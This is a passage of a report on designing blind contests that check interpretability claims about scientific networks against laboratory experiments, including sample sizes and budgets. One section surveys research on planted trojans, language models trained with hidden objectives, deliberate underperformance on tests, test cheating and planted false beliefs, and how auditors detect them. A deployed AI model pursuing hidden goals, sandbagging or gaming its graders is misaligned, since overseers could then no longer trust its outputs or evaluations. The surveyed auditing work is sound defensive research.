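**If the claim about the model passes and the claim about the world fails**, the entrant read the network correctly, but the network had learned something false, or something true only of its training data, like the tint of one hospital's slides. Kendiukhov's gene networks are close to this case. Kendiukhov reports that changing single features had specific effects on the networks' output, but only 6.2 per cent of the transcription factors in the main test gave a response specific to their known targets. The network's developers would want to know about such a result, even though it earns no points for biology.

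**If the claim about the model fails but the claim about the world passes**, the entrant may have guessed well or relied on knowledge of biology. Or the network may use the feature but have a backup that took over when organisers removed it. The entrant should keep the points for the forecast but get no credit for reading the network.

**Both claims fail.** The entrant probably misread the network, and the failed experiment is no evidence about what the network had learned.

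Because the first stage needs only computing time, organisers may use it to choose which claims to test in the laboratory. If they test only the claims that pass, they can't find out whether passing makes a claim more likely to be true of the world. If they can afford 100 experiments, they could reserve 20 for randomly chosen claims that failed, and combine the results over several rounds.

### Finding out why a prediction failed

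If the entrant predicts that silencing A will lower B, and B stays the same, the error could be in the reading of the network, the network itself, the step from the claim to the measurement, or the experiment.

The first stage should catch most misreadings. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* how common they can be. They generated new pictures from descriptions of what individual units in an image network respond to, then checked whether the units responded. One unit had two candidate descriptions, both based on images that activated it strongly. New pictures of a "curly dense coat" activated it 98 per cent of the time, but pictures of "small round beards" did so only 26 per cent of the time. In a larger network, pictures generated from the best earlier method's descriptions activated the units 58 per cent of the time on average.

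If the entrant's reading passes, organisers can look at the network's ordinary output. If the output also predicted a fall in B, the network was probably wrong about these cells. If it correctly predicted no change, the entrant may have found a real rule but missed a second rule that cancels it.

Testing the inference from a claim to a predicted measurement requires a separate experiment. The network may have learned that A's protein attaches to the DNA next to gene B, and the entrant may have inferred from this that B depends on A. But proteins often attach to DNA without affecting the nearest gene. If B turns out not to depend on A, and a laboratory still finds A's protein next to B, then the claim was right but the inference was wrong.

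To check the experiment, the laboratory should measure both A, which the silencing may hardly have reduced, and a gene that A is already known to control. If A's activity barely fell or the known gene didn't respond, organisers should declare no result.

Entrants will ask for these checks mainly when they have lost, so organisers should choose the predictions to investigate at random. They should include some that came true, because two mistakes can cancel out. If a network has wrongly learned that A lowers B, and the entrant misreads the direction, the entrant will correctly predict that A raises B.

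### How many claims a contest needs

Suppose 40 per cent of the claims from network internals come true, compared with 20 per cent of a control's claims. Organisers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large (the test's power) and accept a 5 per cent chance of announcing a difference when there is none. If p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates and p̄ is their average, the number of claims each side needs is

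n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. With hit rates of 40 and 20 per cent, n is just over 81, so each side needs 82 claims, for a total of 164 experiments. All of CASP16 had 101 targets. If the true hit rates were 30 and 20 per cent, each side would need 294 claims.

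Organisers can avoid many of these experiments by having the entrant and the control answer the same questions, because each experiment then tests both. Only the questions that one side gets right and the other gets wrong help to separate them. The more the two sides' successes overlap, the fewer questions organisers need.

| Design | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Each side makes its own claims | 164 |
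| Same questions, successes unrelated | 84 |
| Same questions, entrant also gets three quarters of the control's successes | 57 |
| Same questions, entrant also gets all of the control's successes | 37 |

CASP16's 101 targets would be enough for any of the designs with shared questions, but CASP divides its targets among categories. CASP16 had 42 targets for RNA and 40 for protein complexes, which would be enough only for the most favourable case. CASP can manage with so few because GDT_TS and similar scores contain much more information than a hit or a miss.

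Organisers can easily give controls the same set questions as entrants. Claims that entrants choose themselves are harder to use this way, because a control that agrees with every claim will have the same hit rate as the entrant. Organisers could mix in decoys, such as the same claim about a randomly chosen gene, and ask each control to pick out the true claims. They would have to test the decoys too, which is affordable when one experiment measures many genes.

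Two things increase the number of claims needed. First, claims tested in the same experiment tend to succeed or fail together. If each silenced gene tests eight claims and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.1, organisers need 1.7 times as many claims, or 140 on each side instead of 82. Second, a contest has many entrants. If 20 of them are no better than the control, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one appears significantly better is about 40 per cent. Dividing the 5 per cent significance level by 20 corrects for this but raises the requirement from 82 claims on each side to 156.

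A new contest could avoid some of this by first pooling all the entrants who read network internals and comparing their combined results with those of the controls. This would test whether the approach works at all, with far fewer experiments than ranking the entrants.

### Is a useful prediction enough?

Someone with a disease to treat may not care whether reading the internals earned the score. A prediction that leads to a good test for Alzheimer's is valuable whether it came from a feature, a language model or a lucky guess. Medicine has adopted many treatments before anyone understood how they worked.

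This is a good argument for paying entrants for correct predictions regardless of method and for letting controls win prizes, but the competition would still need controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a test of usefulness can also give false positives if it lacks a proper comparison. A funder who sees a 40 per cent hit rate will want to know whether to hire interpretability researchers next year, and could save the money if specialists with no access to the network also reach 40 per cent.

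Supporters of interpretability can answer that an explanation should keep working when conditions change. Martian, an interpretability company, argues that generalisation is the advantage explanations have over predictions, and that methods should be compared directly with simple, competitive baselines. It also warns that most current findings have not been shown to hold beyond the narrow data they came from.

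A contest can test this answer. In a hypothetical case, a network diagnoses a disease with an AUROC of 0.82 at the hospital that supplied its training data and 0.64 at a second hospital. A rule read out of the network scores 0.77 at the first and 0.75 at the second. A contest held only at the first hospital would make reading the internals look like a waste of effort, even though the rule is clearly better at the second.

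Organisers should therefore set some questions in conditions far from the training data, such as another type of cell or a hospital with different equipment, and enter the same controls for those questions. If entrants who read the internals have no advantage even there, people who only want useful predictions will have a strong reason to use the method that needs the fewest resources.

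## Contests that already score interpretability methods

Organisers don't need a laboratory to test a claim about a model if they hid the answer in the network themselves or can compute it by running the network. The table lists several contests that already work in one of these ways, along with a prize that has no answer key.

| Contest | What entrants have to find | Where the right answer comes from |
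|---|---|---|
| SaTML competition, 2023–2024 | The trigger of a flaw in an image classifier | The organisers planted the flaw |
| Blind audits, 2025–2026 | A hidden behaviour in a language model | Another team trained the behaviour in |
| White-Box Estimation Challenge, 2026 | The average output of a random network | The organisers ran the network on a huge number of inputs |
| AIMO Interpretability Challenge, 2026 | Whether a language model solved a maths problem robustly | The organisers tested the models on altered problems |
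| Martian prize | Anything that advances interpretability | There is none, and judges assess each paper |

### Flaws planted in an image classifier

SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, hosted a competition that ended in March 2024. The organisers had planted 16 flaws, called trojans, in an image classifier. Each had a trigger that made the network give a particular wrong answer. For example, a fork in the picture made it answer "cicada" 31 per cent of the time (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*). Other triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face, or changes of style, such as a wood-grain texture.

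The organisers published 12 of the triggers in advance. For each one, entrants used their method to produce ten pictures or captions. The organisers showed these to 100 people, who tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. A team led by Jieun Yun beat the best earlier method's 49 per cent.

This part was not blind, because entrants could adjust their methods until the pictures resembled triggers they already knew. The other four triggers were secret. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* reports that two of the five entrants identified all four, two identified three, and one identified a single trigger. The entrants had no list of options to choose from, so they probably did not succeed by luck.

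Both entrants who found all four secrets compared the flawed network with an ordinary one. One of them, Angus Nicolson, looked for concepts that affected the flawed network's answers but not the ordinary network's. A pathologist usually can't do this, because nobody has a second tumour network that learned everything except the unknown biology.

The secret triggers were also all objects. Style triggers were hard to find even when entrants knew what they were looking for, so every entrant might have missed a secret one. Casper and colleagues describe planted flaws as a basic sanity check for interpretability tools, and note that real faults may not resemble them.

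Identifying a trigger doesn't explain how a fork leads the network to the label "cicada". An earlier pair of puzzles required more of an explanation, because people had to work out the rule behind a network's training labels. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes the solution to the first. The network had developed both detectors and "anti-detectors" for one particular image, and gave the label 1 whenever either kind responded. Organizers who want this kind of explanation have to ask for more than the name of a trigger.

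### Behaviours hidden in language models

In a blind audit, one team trains a hidden behaviour into a language model and others try to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams succeeded. The model's hidden objective was to please the automated systems that graded it during training, even at the expense of good answers. The successful teams' tools included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and unusual prompts, such as asking the model to write the user's side of a conversation. The fourth team had neither the weights nor the training data, so we cannot tell from this exercise which of the two made the difference.

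It also could not measure false alarms, because it included no harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included some. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five language models. It trained two to do worse than they could on certain tests, and gave the other three odd but harmless habits as decoys. The auditors then stated how likely each model was to be underperforming.

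After 160 hours of work, the auditors were right about one of the five models and had wrongly flagged all three harmless decoys. They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, and were right about two. Calling every model harmless would have been right about three. Probes correctly flagged one of the underperforming models but also flagged decoys.

Five models are too few to measure the auditors' skill, because someone tossing a coin would get at most one right 19 per cent of the time. But without the decoys, nobody would have known how often the auditors raised false alarms. A contest on scientific claims should likewise include networks that have not learned the pattern in question.

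Audits by people are slow, and a person can't repeat one after learning the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 models by training each of 14 hidden behaviours into a language model in four ways. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, about 11,600 investigations in total. It made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour at the end of each investigation, and succeeded if any was right.

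With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without using the audited model's internals. It used a second language model to write many varied texts for the audited model to continue. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. On one model trained to oppose AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from one run in 16 to eight, but two tools that did not use the internals reached 15.

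Sometimes the agent had the evidence and failed to use it. One model had a hidden habit of cheating on programming tests, and the autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. The scores therefore depend on the agent's skill as well as on the interpretability tool. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a stronger agent might learn more from the same features.

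### Averages that a computer can calculate

Planting a behaviour takes work, but some facts about a network need only computing time. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation unrelated to the Arc Institute, based its White-Box Estimation Challenge on one of them. Entrants wrote programs that received a network's weights and estimated its average output over random inputs. Each layer of the network calculates

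hₖ = max(0, Wₖhₖ₋₁)

where h₀ is the random input, Wₖ contains the weights of layer k, and negative values become zero. The entrant had to estimate the average of each value in the last layer.

According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, no exact formula for these averages exists, so the organisers ran each network on a very large number of inputs to get a reference answer. Entrants had a much smaller computing budget. If C is the computation an entry used and B is the budget, then

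score = mean squared error × max(0.5, C / B)

Lower is better, and an entry gained nothing more by using less than half the budget.

The simplest method is sampling: running the network on as many random inputs as the budget allows and averaging the outputs. It requires no understanding of the weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) allowed sampling because it ultimately wants whichever method works best, but it wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best methods to avoid sampling altogether.

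The first phase used networks with 32 layers, and according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), its best methods were mostly variations on sampling. One of them, described in skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling. It replaced the random inputs with a fixed set of 66,048 evenly spread directions, the same for every network. By contrast, a participant's survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, found that a standard way of calculating the averages layer by layer from the weights had about 40 times the error of plain sampling.

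Among the published methods, running the network beat reading its weights. The organisers learned this because they included the control in the contest. For the second phase, they made the networks wider and only 16 layers deep to give weight-based methods a better chance. This is a sensible way to encourage new methods, but a contest meant to test whether reading the internals helps in general should keep some of its original targets.

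The top scores on the first-phase leaderboard are harder to interpret. The leaders' errors were roughly a hundred times smaller than those of the best published methods, and the leaders had not explained their methods when the survey appeared in August. Separately, *Phase 1 final evaluation question* (marius_binner, 2026) pointed to an entry that used the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. Its program may have treated the public networks specially. AIcrowd's rules base the final ranking on newly generated networks, which would expose such a program, but few contests can replace their targets so easily.

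The second phase closed on 17 October 2026. A participant's forum post gave 15 November as the date for announcing winners, but no final results seem to have appeared by early December.

ARC's research also bears on whether reading a network should be expected to win. It conjectures that for any calculation with random inputs, some method based on the calculation's structure is at least as accurate as sampling. On 4 December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, reported on a stronger version. The average of N random runs has an expected squared error proportional to 1/N. Adding up this error for one run, two runs, three runs and so on gives a total proportional to

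1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …

which grows without limit. The stronger conjecture held that some structural method always keeps the total finite, and so strictly beats sampling. ARC found such methods for several kinds of problem, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The weaker conjecture, that structural methods can at least match sampling, is still open.

This contest uses random networks, which have learned nothing, so it cannot test whether an entrant can read knowledge out of a network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats random networks as a first step towards trained ones. Trained networks are hard to explain even when they are tiny. Those in ARC's *AlgZoo* collection each have fewer than 1,500 parameters and still lack a full explanation.

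### Robust and spurious solutions to maths problems

The AIMO Interpretability Challenge uses networks trained for a real purpose. AIMO, the AI Mathematical Olympiad, is a contest in which AI systems solve new olympiad problems. In the interpretability challenge, an entrant's program receives a problem and a language model, and decides whether the model solves that problem robustly.

The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* describes how the organisers determine the correct classifications. For each problem, they choose the highest-ranked model that passes all their robustness checks and the highest-ranked one that they have shown to rely on a spurious pattern. They show this reliance by altering the problem and checking how the model responds. For example, a model might solve a problem correctly, then give the same answer after the organisers change a number that should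 have changed it. The score is the share of cases that the program classifies correctly, with a separate ranking for models below 10 billion parameters.

This answer key is less certain than a planted one, because a model that passes every check may rely on a pattern nobody thought to check. Programs could also score well by using shortcuts. If the same few models supply most of the robust examples, a program could learn to recognise those models without examining how they solve anything, much as a tumour network can learn to recognise a hospital. A program might also do well by testing the model on a few altered versions of the problem, without examining its internals. Organisers could enter programs that use only these shortcuts as controls.

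Entries closed on 25 October 2026, and the workshop is due on 11 December. No results seem to be public yet.

Judges award Martian's $1 million prize without an answer key, so errors in a key cannot affect the result. They consider how much progress a paper could make on problems such as generalisation and scale, with a focus on models that write code. Martian chose code partly because people can run a program and inspect each step. The prize can reward an idea that no existing contest would test, but winning would not show that a paper's claims are correct. Martian also wants more benchmarks in which researchers know the true mechanism.

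### Does skill at finding planted answers carry over?

A tool that finds planted behaviours may miss something a network learned gradually alongside thousands of other things, because planting can leave unusually strong traces. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by giving a finished model extra training on examples of it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 such models with the originals and found strong traces of the extra training, even in the models' internal activity on unrelated text. These traces were far stronger than those of ordinary chat training.

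Some planted answers can be found with even simpler tricks. *Believe It or Not* (2025) planted false facts in models by training them on invented documents. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the planted fact, because the documents had described it as surprising. An entrant who discovered this trick would score well without getting better at finding anything else.

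The most direct evidence comes from Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained small language models to have one of three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, using several training methods for each habit. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Then they tried to identify the habits with four tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity.

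With the oracles, they identified the habit an average of 41.1 per cent of the time in models they had trained on it directly. They identified it only 10.8 per cent of the time when they mixed the habit into one of the model's regular training stages, which is closer to how a network would learn something naturally, and 16.3 per cent of the time when the model had picked it up by imitating another model's answers. Sparse autoencoders gave too little signal to include in the main results.

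Ranking tools on one kind of planted model could therefore be misleading. Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar spread, with average success across tools ranging from 51.3 per cent on the easiest type of model to 22.2 per cent on the hardest. Szablewski and colleagues also found that the best results generally required comparison with the original model, as in the SaTML contest. Their models had only about a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones.

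Planted answers can also be wrong. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its supposed behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed, so an auditor who found no hidden behaviour in one of the other six might have been right.

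These studies show that planted answers vary greatly in difficulty. None of them ranked the same entrants on both planted and real answers, so it remains unknown whether the entrants who are best at finding planted answers are also best at finding real ones. A contest with a laboratory stage could test this by comparing each entrant's score on planted answers with their score on claims about the world. If the true correlation between the two scores were 0.5, organisers would need about 29 entrants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. CACHE invites 25 teams at a time, so a contest of that size would need to combine two rounds.

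### Planted answers as a first stage

In a two-stage test, planted answers would let organisers check an entrant's method as well as each individual claim about the model.

For a contest on gene regulation, organisers could invent a rule, such as "silencing A lowers B, but only when C is active", and alter the training data to match it. They would train some networks on the altered data and others on the original. Entrants would receive all the networks without labels, state the probability that each contains an invented rule, and describe any rule they find. Stanford AI Measurement Science's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* already scores forecasts about AI systems in a similar way. Entrants' programs predict whether a system answered a question correctly, and the organisers use the Brier score to compare those predictions with responses they have never released.

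Research on language models suggests several precautions. Organisers should include the invented rule from the start of training instead of adding it afterwards, and should use more than one training method. Before the contest, they should check that the network's predictions follow the rule and that the network still does its normal job. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends the second check because a damaged network is a poor guide to how capable ones work. Organisers should not give entrants a copy trained without the rule for comparison, since no such copy will exist for the real question.

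Entrants would then apply the same method to a network trained on real data, and organisers would test the resulting readings with interventions before choosing which claims to send to the laboratory. The benefit would depend on how often a correct reading of the network is also true of nature. If 30 per cent of entrants' readings are correct, and the first stage passes 80 per cent of correct readings and 10 per cent of wrong ones, about 77 per cent of the readings that pass will be correct.

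Suppose also that a claim about the world comes true 40 per cent of the time if the reading behind it is correct, and 20 per cent of the time if it is wrong. Without the first stage, 100 experiments would confirm about 26 claims. With it, they would confirm about 35, which is worth some computing time. Even a perfect first stage would raise the number only to 40, because the network would still be wrong about nature in the other 60 cases.

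## Organisers, incentives and money

A blind competition needs people to find targets, recruit laboratories and keep the software running between rounds. For CASP, a small centre at the University of California, Davis does this work. *Science* and the health-news site STAT reported that it had two full-time staff in 2025. The centre registers entrants, collects and checks targets and predictions, calculates scores and supplies the assessors with data, according to the NIH record of the grant that supported it, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*. By 2024 it was doing this for nine broad categories, as *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* describes.

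### How CASP nearly closed

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave the centre $638,990 in the 2024 fiscal year, under a grant that began in 2012. A round takes two years, so at that rate CASP16 cost about $1.28 million, or roughly $12,700 for each of its 101 targets and $10 for each submission. The cost was this low because the laboratories paid for their own experiments and the entrants paid for their own computing.

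NIH occasionally added money for specific purposes. NIH's *Prospective analysis to determine model accuracy performance and boundaries* (2022) records a supplement of $297,890 for work on the accuracy of predictions after AlphaFold2. But by the 2024 conference, CASP described its funding as "extremely tight". It expected to award no fellowships to successful predictors and asked for donations. Attendees paid between $1,795 and $2,065 for registration and accommodation.

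The grant period ended on 31 May 2025. *Science* and STAT reported that the centre's money would run out that August, and that Google DeepMind then made a one-time gift to keep it going for about twelve months.

If those months began in August 2025, the gift ran out around the end of the CASP17 prediction season, before the assessment and the conference. It is unclear who paid for the rest. CASP's website still names the NIH's National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS) as its sponsor, but that line could date from the old grant.

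Rescue funding that lasts one year is a poor fit for a contest that runs on a two-year cycle. Laboratories need to know that a round will take place before they agree to hold back a structure, and assessors have to keep several months free. The organisers of a new contest should therefore secure the money for a whole round before they announce it.

### When a past winner pays

With its gift, DeepMind became the funder of a competition it had won in 2018 and 2020. CASP's scientific advisory board includes John Jumper, one of AlphaFold2's creators, and David Baker, whose laboratory came second in 2020. There is no sign that DeepMind influenced a result, but organisers who depend on one company may hesitate to make decisions it would dislike, such as adding a category in which its software does badly.

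For CASP17, the organisers asked for targets on which AlphaFold3 performs poorly. This is some evidence of independence, although a company developing a better program might also welcome harder targets.

CASP's other safeguards, such as barring assessors from entering the categories they judge and publishing every prediction, mostly protect the scoring. Gilson, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* that, as a further precaution, they knew each group only by a number until they had finished their initial assessment. Gilson also disclosed that he had co-founded one company and advised four others.

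Hiding names doesn't help when assessors run a company's program themselves as a control, as they did with AlphaFold3 in that category. It beat every entrant, none of whom could have used it for this task because no suitable version was public at the time. This happened before DeepMind's gift, but a similar result after it would make people suspicious. Gilson and colleagues published their settings, so a sceptic can repeat the run. A contest that takes money from a developer should also have someone with no ties to that developer run the control.

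Even with these safeguards, a funder can leave. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reports that DeepMind has disbanded the group that became known through CASP. A company can lose interest in a subject for good business reasons. Several smaller funders would be safer than one large one, especially if the organisers publish how much each gives and on what conditions.

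### Why D3R stopped

The Drug Design Data Resource (D3R) ran blind contests in predicting how drug-like molecules bind to proteins. According to NIGMS's *Drug Design Data Resource* (2016), the institute funded D3R at the University of California, San Diego, to continue an earlier programme at the University of Michigan. One aim was to gather unpublished data from drug companies.

D3R's organisers suspended its contests after NIH closed the programme that had paid for D3R, not for lack of interest. Three of the contests between 2016 and 2019 attracted 49, 28 and 51 laboratories, and the last of these received 407 submissions. D3R's website includes a later application to NIH, but in 2025 Gilson and colleagues still described D3R and similar contests as "at best, in abeyance".

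CASP took up the prediction of binding strength in 2024. In D3R's contests, the best first-stage predictions had an average Kendall's tau of 0.48. The best in CASP16 reached about 0.4. These scores give no sign of progress, but because the targets were different, they don't show that the methods got worse either. D3R ran no rounds in between, so it is hard to tell whether anything worked better in the meantime.

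NIH funding ended for both CASP and D3R. CASP survived partly because it had helped make AlphaFold2 famous, and the rich company behind that program was willing to pay. D3R never had a comparable winner, and no organiser can count on getting one.

### What each side gets out of it

Laboratories that give CASP a structure delay its release and risk losing the credit if another group publishes first. Co-authorship and the occasional useful prediction make up for some of this, and a laboratory that wasn't ready to publish anyway loses little. Even so, CASP says that good targets have become harder to find now that it concentrates on problems deep learning hasn't solved.

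Drug companies can contribute old data at little cost, but somebody has to check that the data are still unpublished. After CASP16, Gilson and colleagues found that 17 of the binding strengths had already appeared in Roche's patents and that another group had published one more. Five structures of the viral protein Mpro had also been in the public archive well before the deadline. The assessors removed all of these from the main results. Including the published binding strengths would have made little difference, but a similar leak could affect the results of a future contest more.

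Entrants compete for recognition, since CASP offers no prize money. Mao and Yang, reporting for Xinhua, call CASP the "Olympics" of protein structure prediction. In their report, the chief scientist of the supercomputer centre in Tianjin presents his team's first places as proof of what supercomputers and AI can do together. Such a result can help an institution win its next grant. The conference also offers talks for younger researchers, and in 2024 it included a job fair for them.

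The organisers wrote in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that the assessors had done "an enormous amount of work" and that CASP could not function without them. Assessors apparently receive no fee, but they get a journal paper, a place on the conference programme and an early look at everybody's methods. Yuan and colleagues listed CASP's grant among their funding sources, but one of them works at the Davis centre, so this doesn't show that the grant paid the outside experts.

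### Would companies enter a contest on network internals?

A company that sells interpretability tools or diagnostic tests has more to lose from a public test than a university group does. If a larger public test of Goodfire's fragment-length finding gave an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance, Goodfire's potential customers would hear about it. If the test succeeded, the company would gain some credibility, but many of its customers may already be satisfied.

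CASP16 suggests that companies are more willing to supply data than to expose their methods. Roche alone provided 208 of the 229 scored protein–ligand structures, yet Gilson and colleagues note that several methods used at drug companies were missing from the entries. Ranking the compounds by molecular weight, heaviest first, predicted binding strength almost as well as the best entry did. An academic group can still publish such a result, but it would be awkward for a company that charges for its predictions, which helps to explain why a company might stay away.

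Organisers could start with networks whose weights are public, such as Geneformer, and let companies join later. A company might keep its network on its own computers and let entrants record the internal activity and run interventions there. That would protect the weights, but not the company's reputation if an entrant found that the network had learned to recognise hospitals. Some companies will refuse for that reason, so the results will apply only to networks whose owners were willing to open them.

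The assessors would be harder to recruit too, because they would need to understand both the biology and the interpretability methods, and many of the people who do will want to compete. A new contest also lacks CASP's prestige, so its organisers should expect to pay assessors. Academic entrants have a better reason to take part, because a laboratory would test their ideas for free.

### Prizes, requirements and publication

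The Yangtze Cup, a Chinese protein design contest, offers both money and free experiments. Jiang (2026) reports in *“长江杯”全球AI蛋白质设计挑战赛启动* that the prizes total 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000) and that the organisers will make and test at least 5,000 of the entrants' designs. The prize money is at most 200 yuan per tested design, and the experiments may be the better reward for a group without a laboratory.

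A large prize for first place can also undo the benefit of a proper scoring rule. Such a rule encourages honesty in people who want a good score on average, but somebody who only wants to win should take risks. Suppose 20 entrants all believe that a claim has a 60 per cent chance of being true. If 19 of them answer 0.6 and one answers 1, the one who answers 1 will come first 60 per cent of the time. Organisers can reduce the temptation to gamble by ranking entrants over many claims and by spending the prize money on follow-up experiments for everyone who clearly beats the controls.

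Funders could instead require entry, for example by making every team they pay to interpret scientific networks submit at least one prediction per round. This would bring in researchers who would rather not risk a public failure. Andreoletti, Mangul and colleagues observe in *Trust, Reproducibility, and Progress* (2025) that funders, journals and regulators increasingly look to community contests for standards of evidence, so the idea is plausible. But reluctant entrants will tend to submit safe claims, and a research agency can't make a company that spends its own money take part.

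Publishing every entry is the cheapest measure, and the most important because it stops entrants from advertising only their successes. It will put some people off, so organisers might let entrants withhold their names in their first round, provided their predictions and results still appear. An entrant who later mentions a success in public should lose that anonymity, as happened under CASP's 2018 policy.

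Publication should be compulsory from the start, and free experiments should be the main reward. Funders should require entry only after a round or two has shown that the scoring works.

### What 80 tests might cost

The budget below illustrates one year with 80 tests, close to the 84 needed to compare an entrant with a control on the same questions. *Crowdsourced identification of multi-target kinase inhibitors for RET- and TAU- based disease* describes a drug-discovery challenge run by DREAM, a long-standing series of biology contests. Entrants could propose only compounds on sale for $250 per milligram or less. The budget uses that limit as its compound price and assumes one milligram per test. Every other figure is invented.

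| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two full-time staff, with overheads | 2 × $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Gene-silencing tests | 60 × $3,000 | $180,000 |
| Tests of drug-like compounds | 20 × ($250 for the compound + $2,000 for laboratory work) | $45,000 |
| Repeats in a second laboratory | 15 × $3,000 + 5 × $2,250 | $56,250 |
| Computing and data storage | Fixed sum | $60,000 |
| Assessors' fees | 4 × $10,000 | $40,000 |
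| Annual meeting | Fixed sum | $20,000 |
| **Total** | | **$701,250** |

The total is about 10 per cent more than CASP's yearly grant. Experiments account for 40 per cent of the total. If laboratories donated their results, as they do for CASP, the contest would cost $420,000, about a third less than the grant.

The total depends most on the price of gene silencing. If each test cost $10,000 instead of $3,000, the total would rise to about $1.23 million, nearly twice CASP's grant. Organisers should get quotations from laboratories before they decide which claims to accept, and ask for a price for the whole batch, because one large experiment can silence many genes. The compounds hardly affect the total, since all 25, including those for the repeats, cost $6,250 together.

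With 40 tests and half as many repeats, the contest would still cost about $560,000, because the staff, computing and assessors would cost the same. Forty tests would be enough only if the entrant got right nearly everything that the control got right.

### Too many entries

AI agents can now produce entries far faster than laboratories can test them. The coding agents that Zheng tested on CASP16's proteins were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts, so someone who runs such an agent has good reason to submit every attempt.

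For set questions, extra entries don't need extra experiments, but they make it more likely that someone wins by luck. Someone who answers 20 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has a 0.6 per cent chance of getting at least 16 right. If 1,000 entrants do this independently, the chance that at least one of them gets 16 or more right is 99.7 per cent.

Existing contests limit this with caps. CASP accepts five structures per target, and the DREAM challenge accepted five compounds for each of its two problems. CASP also has a rule against extra groups that don't really differ, but it will be harder to enforce when one person can run 50 agents and have each write a plausible description of its method. Organisers should make a named person responsible for every entry and check that person's identity.

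Charging everyone a fee would discourage poorer groups and barely affect large companies. It would be better to test up to five claims per group free and charge the full cost of any more, which is $3,000 for a gene-silencing test in the budget above. Every claim has to count towards the group's score, so that groups can't pay for many tests and count only the lucky results. If points depend on beating a base rate b, an entrant with no real knowledge who states a probability p will lose (p − b)² points per claim on average. With a base rate of 0.5, such an entrant who answers 0.7 on 1,000 claims can expect to lose 40 points.

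Even with a cap, 100 groups could submit 500 claims for 80 tests. The organisers could choose the 80 by lottery, mostly from claims that have already passed the intervention test on the network. A committee would instead have to choose between hundreds of well-written proposals, because agents are good at writing them.

### A checklist for organisers

Andreoletti and colleagues drew up eight principles of trustworthy benchmarking for a workshop at the 2026 Pacific Symposium on Biocomputing. The table applies them to a contest on network internals and shows which part of the illustrative budget would pay for each.

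| Principle | What the organisers would do | Paid for by |
|---|---|---|
| Clear problem and intended use | Make each entry state which cells or patients it covers | Staff |
| Data stewardship | Search patents and archives for leaked results, and check patients' consent | Staff |
| Separation of training and testing | Fix the entries, controls and scoring plan before the experiment | Staff |
| Transparent, meaningful metrics | Score stated probabilities and publish the uncertainty of each result | Staff and assessors |
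| Baselines, ablations and error analysis | Run the controls and investigate a random sample of results | Computing and assessors |
| Reproducible workflows | Archive the code, features and network weights | Storage |
| Sustained infrastructure and governance | Secure several years of funding and publish rules on conflicts of interest | Not covered |
| Equity and generalisability | Repeat some tests in another laboratory and another type of cell | Repeats |

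Storage is cheap, but funding it won't make the workflow reproducible if a company refuses to release its network. The organisers could accept a sealed copy that only the assessors may run. Outsiders would then have to trust the assessors, which is worse than being able to repeat the analysis but better than relying on the company's own account.

The principles don't cover what would persuade people to take part, or what to do with thousands of entries from agents. Under them, platforms should be long-lived, but CASP still did not have secure funding for such a platform after 30 years. At $701,250 a year, a new contest would need about $2.1 million to guarantee its first three years.
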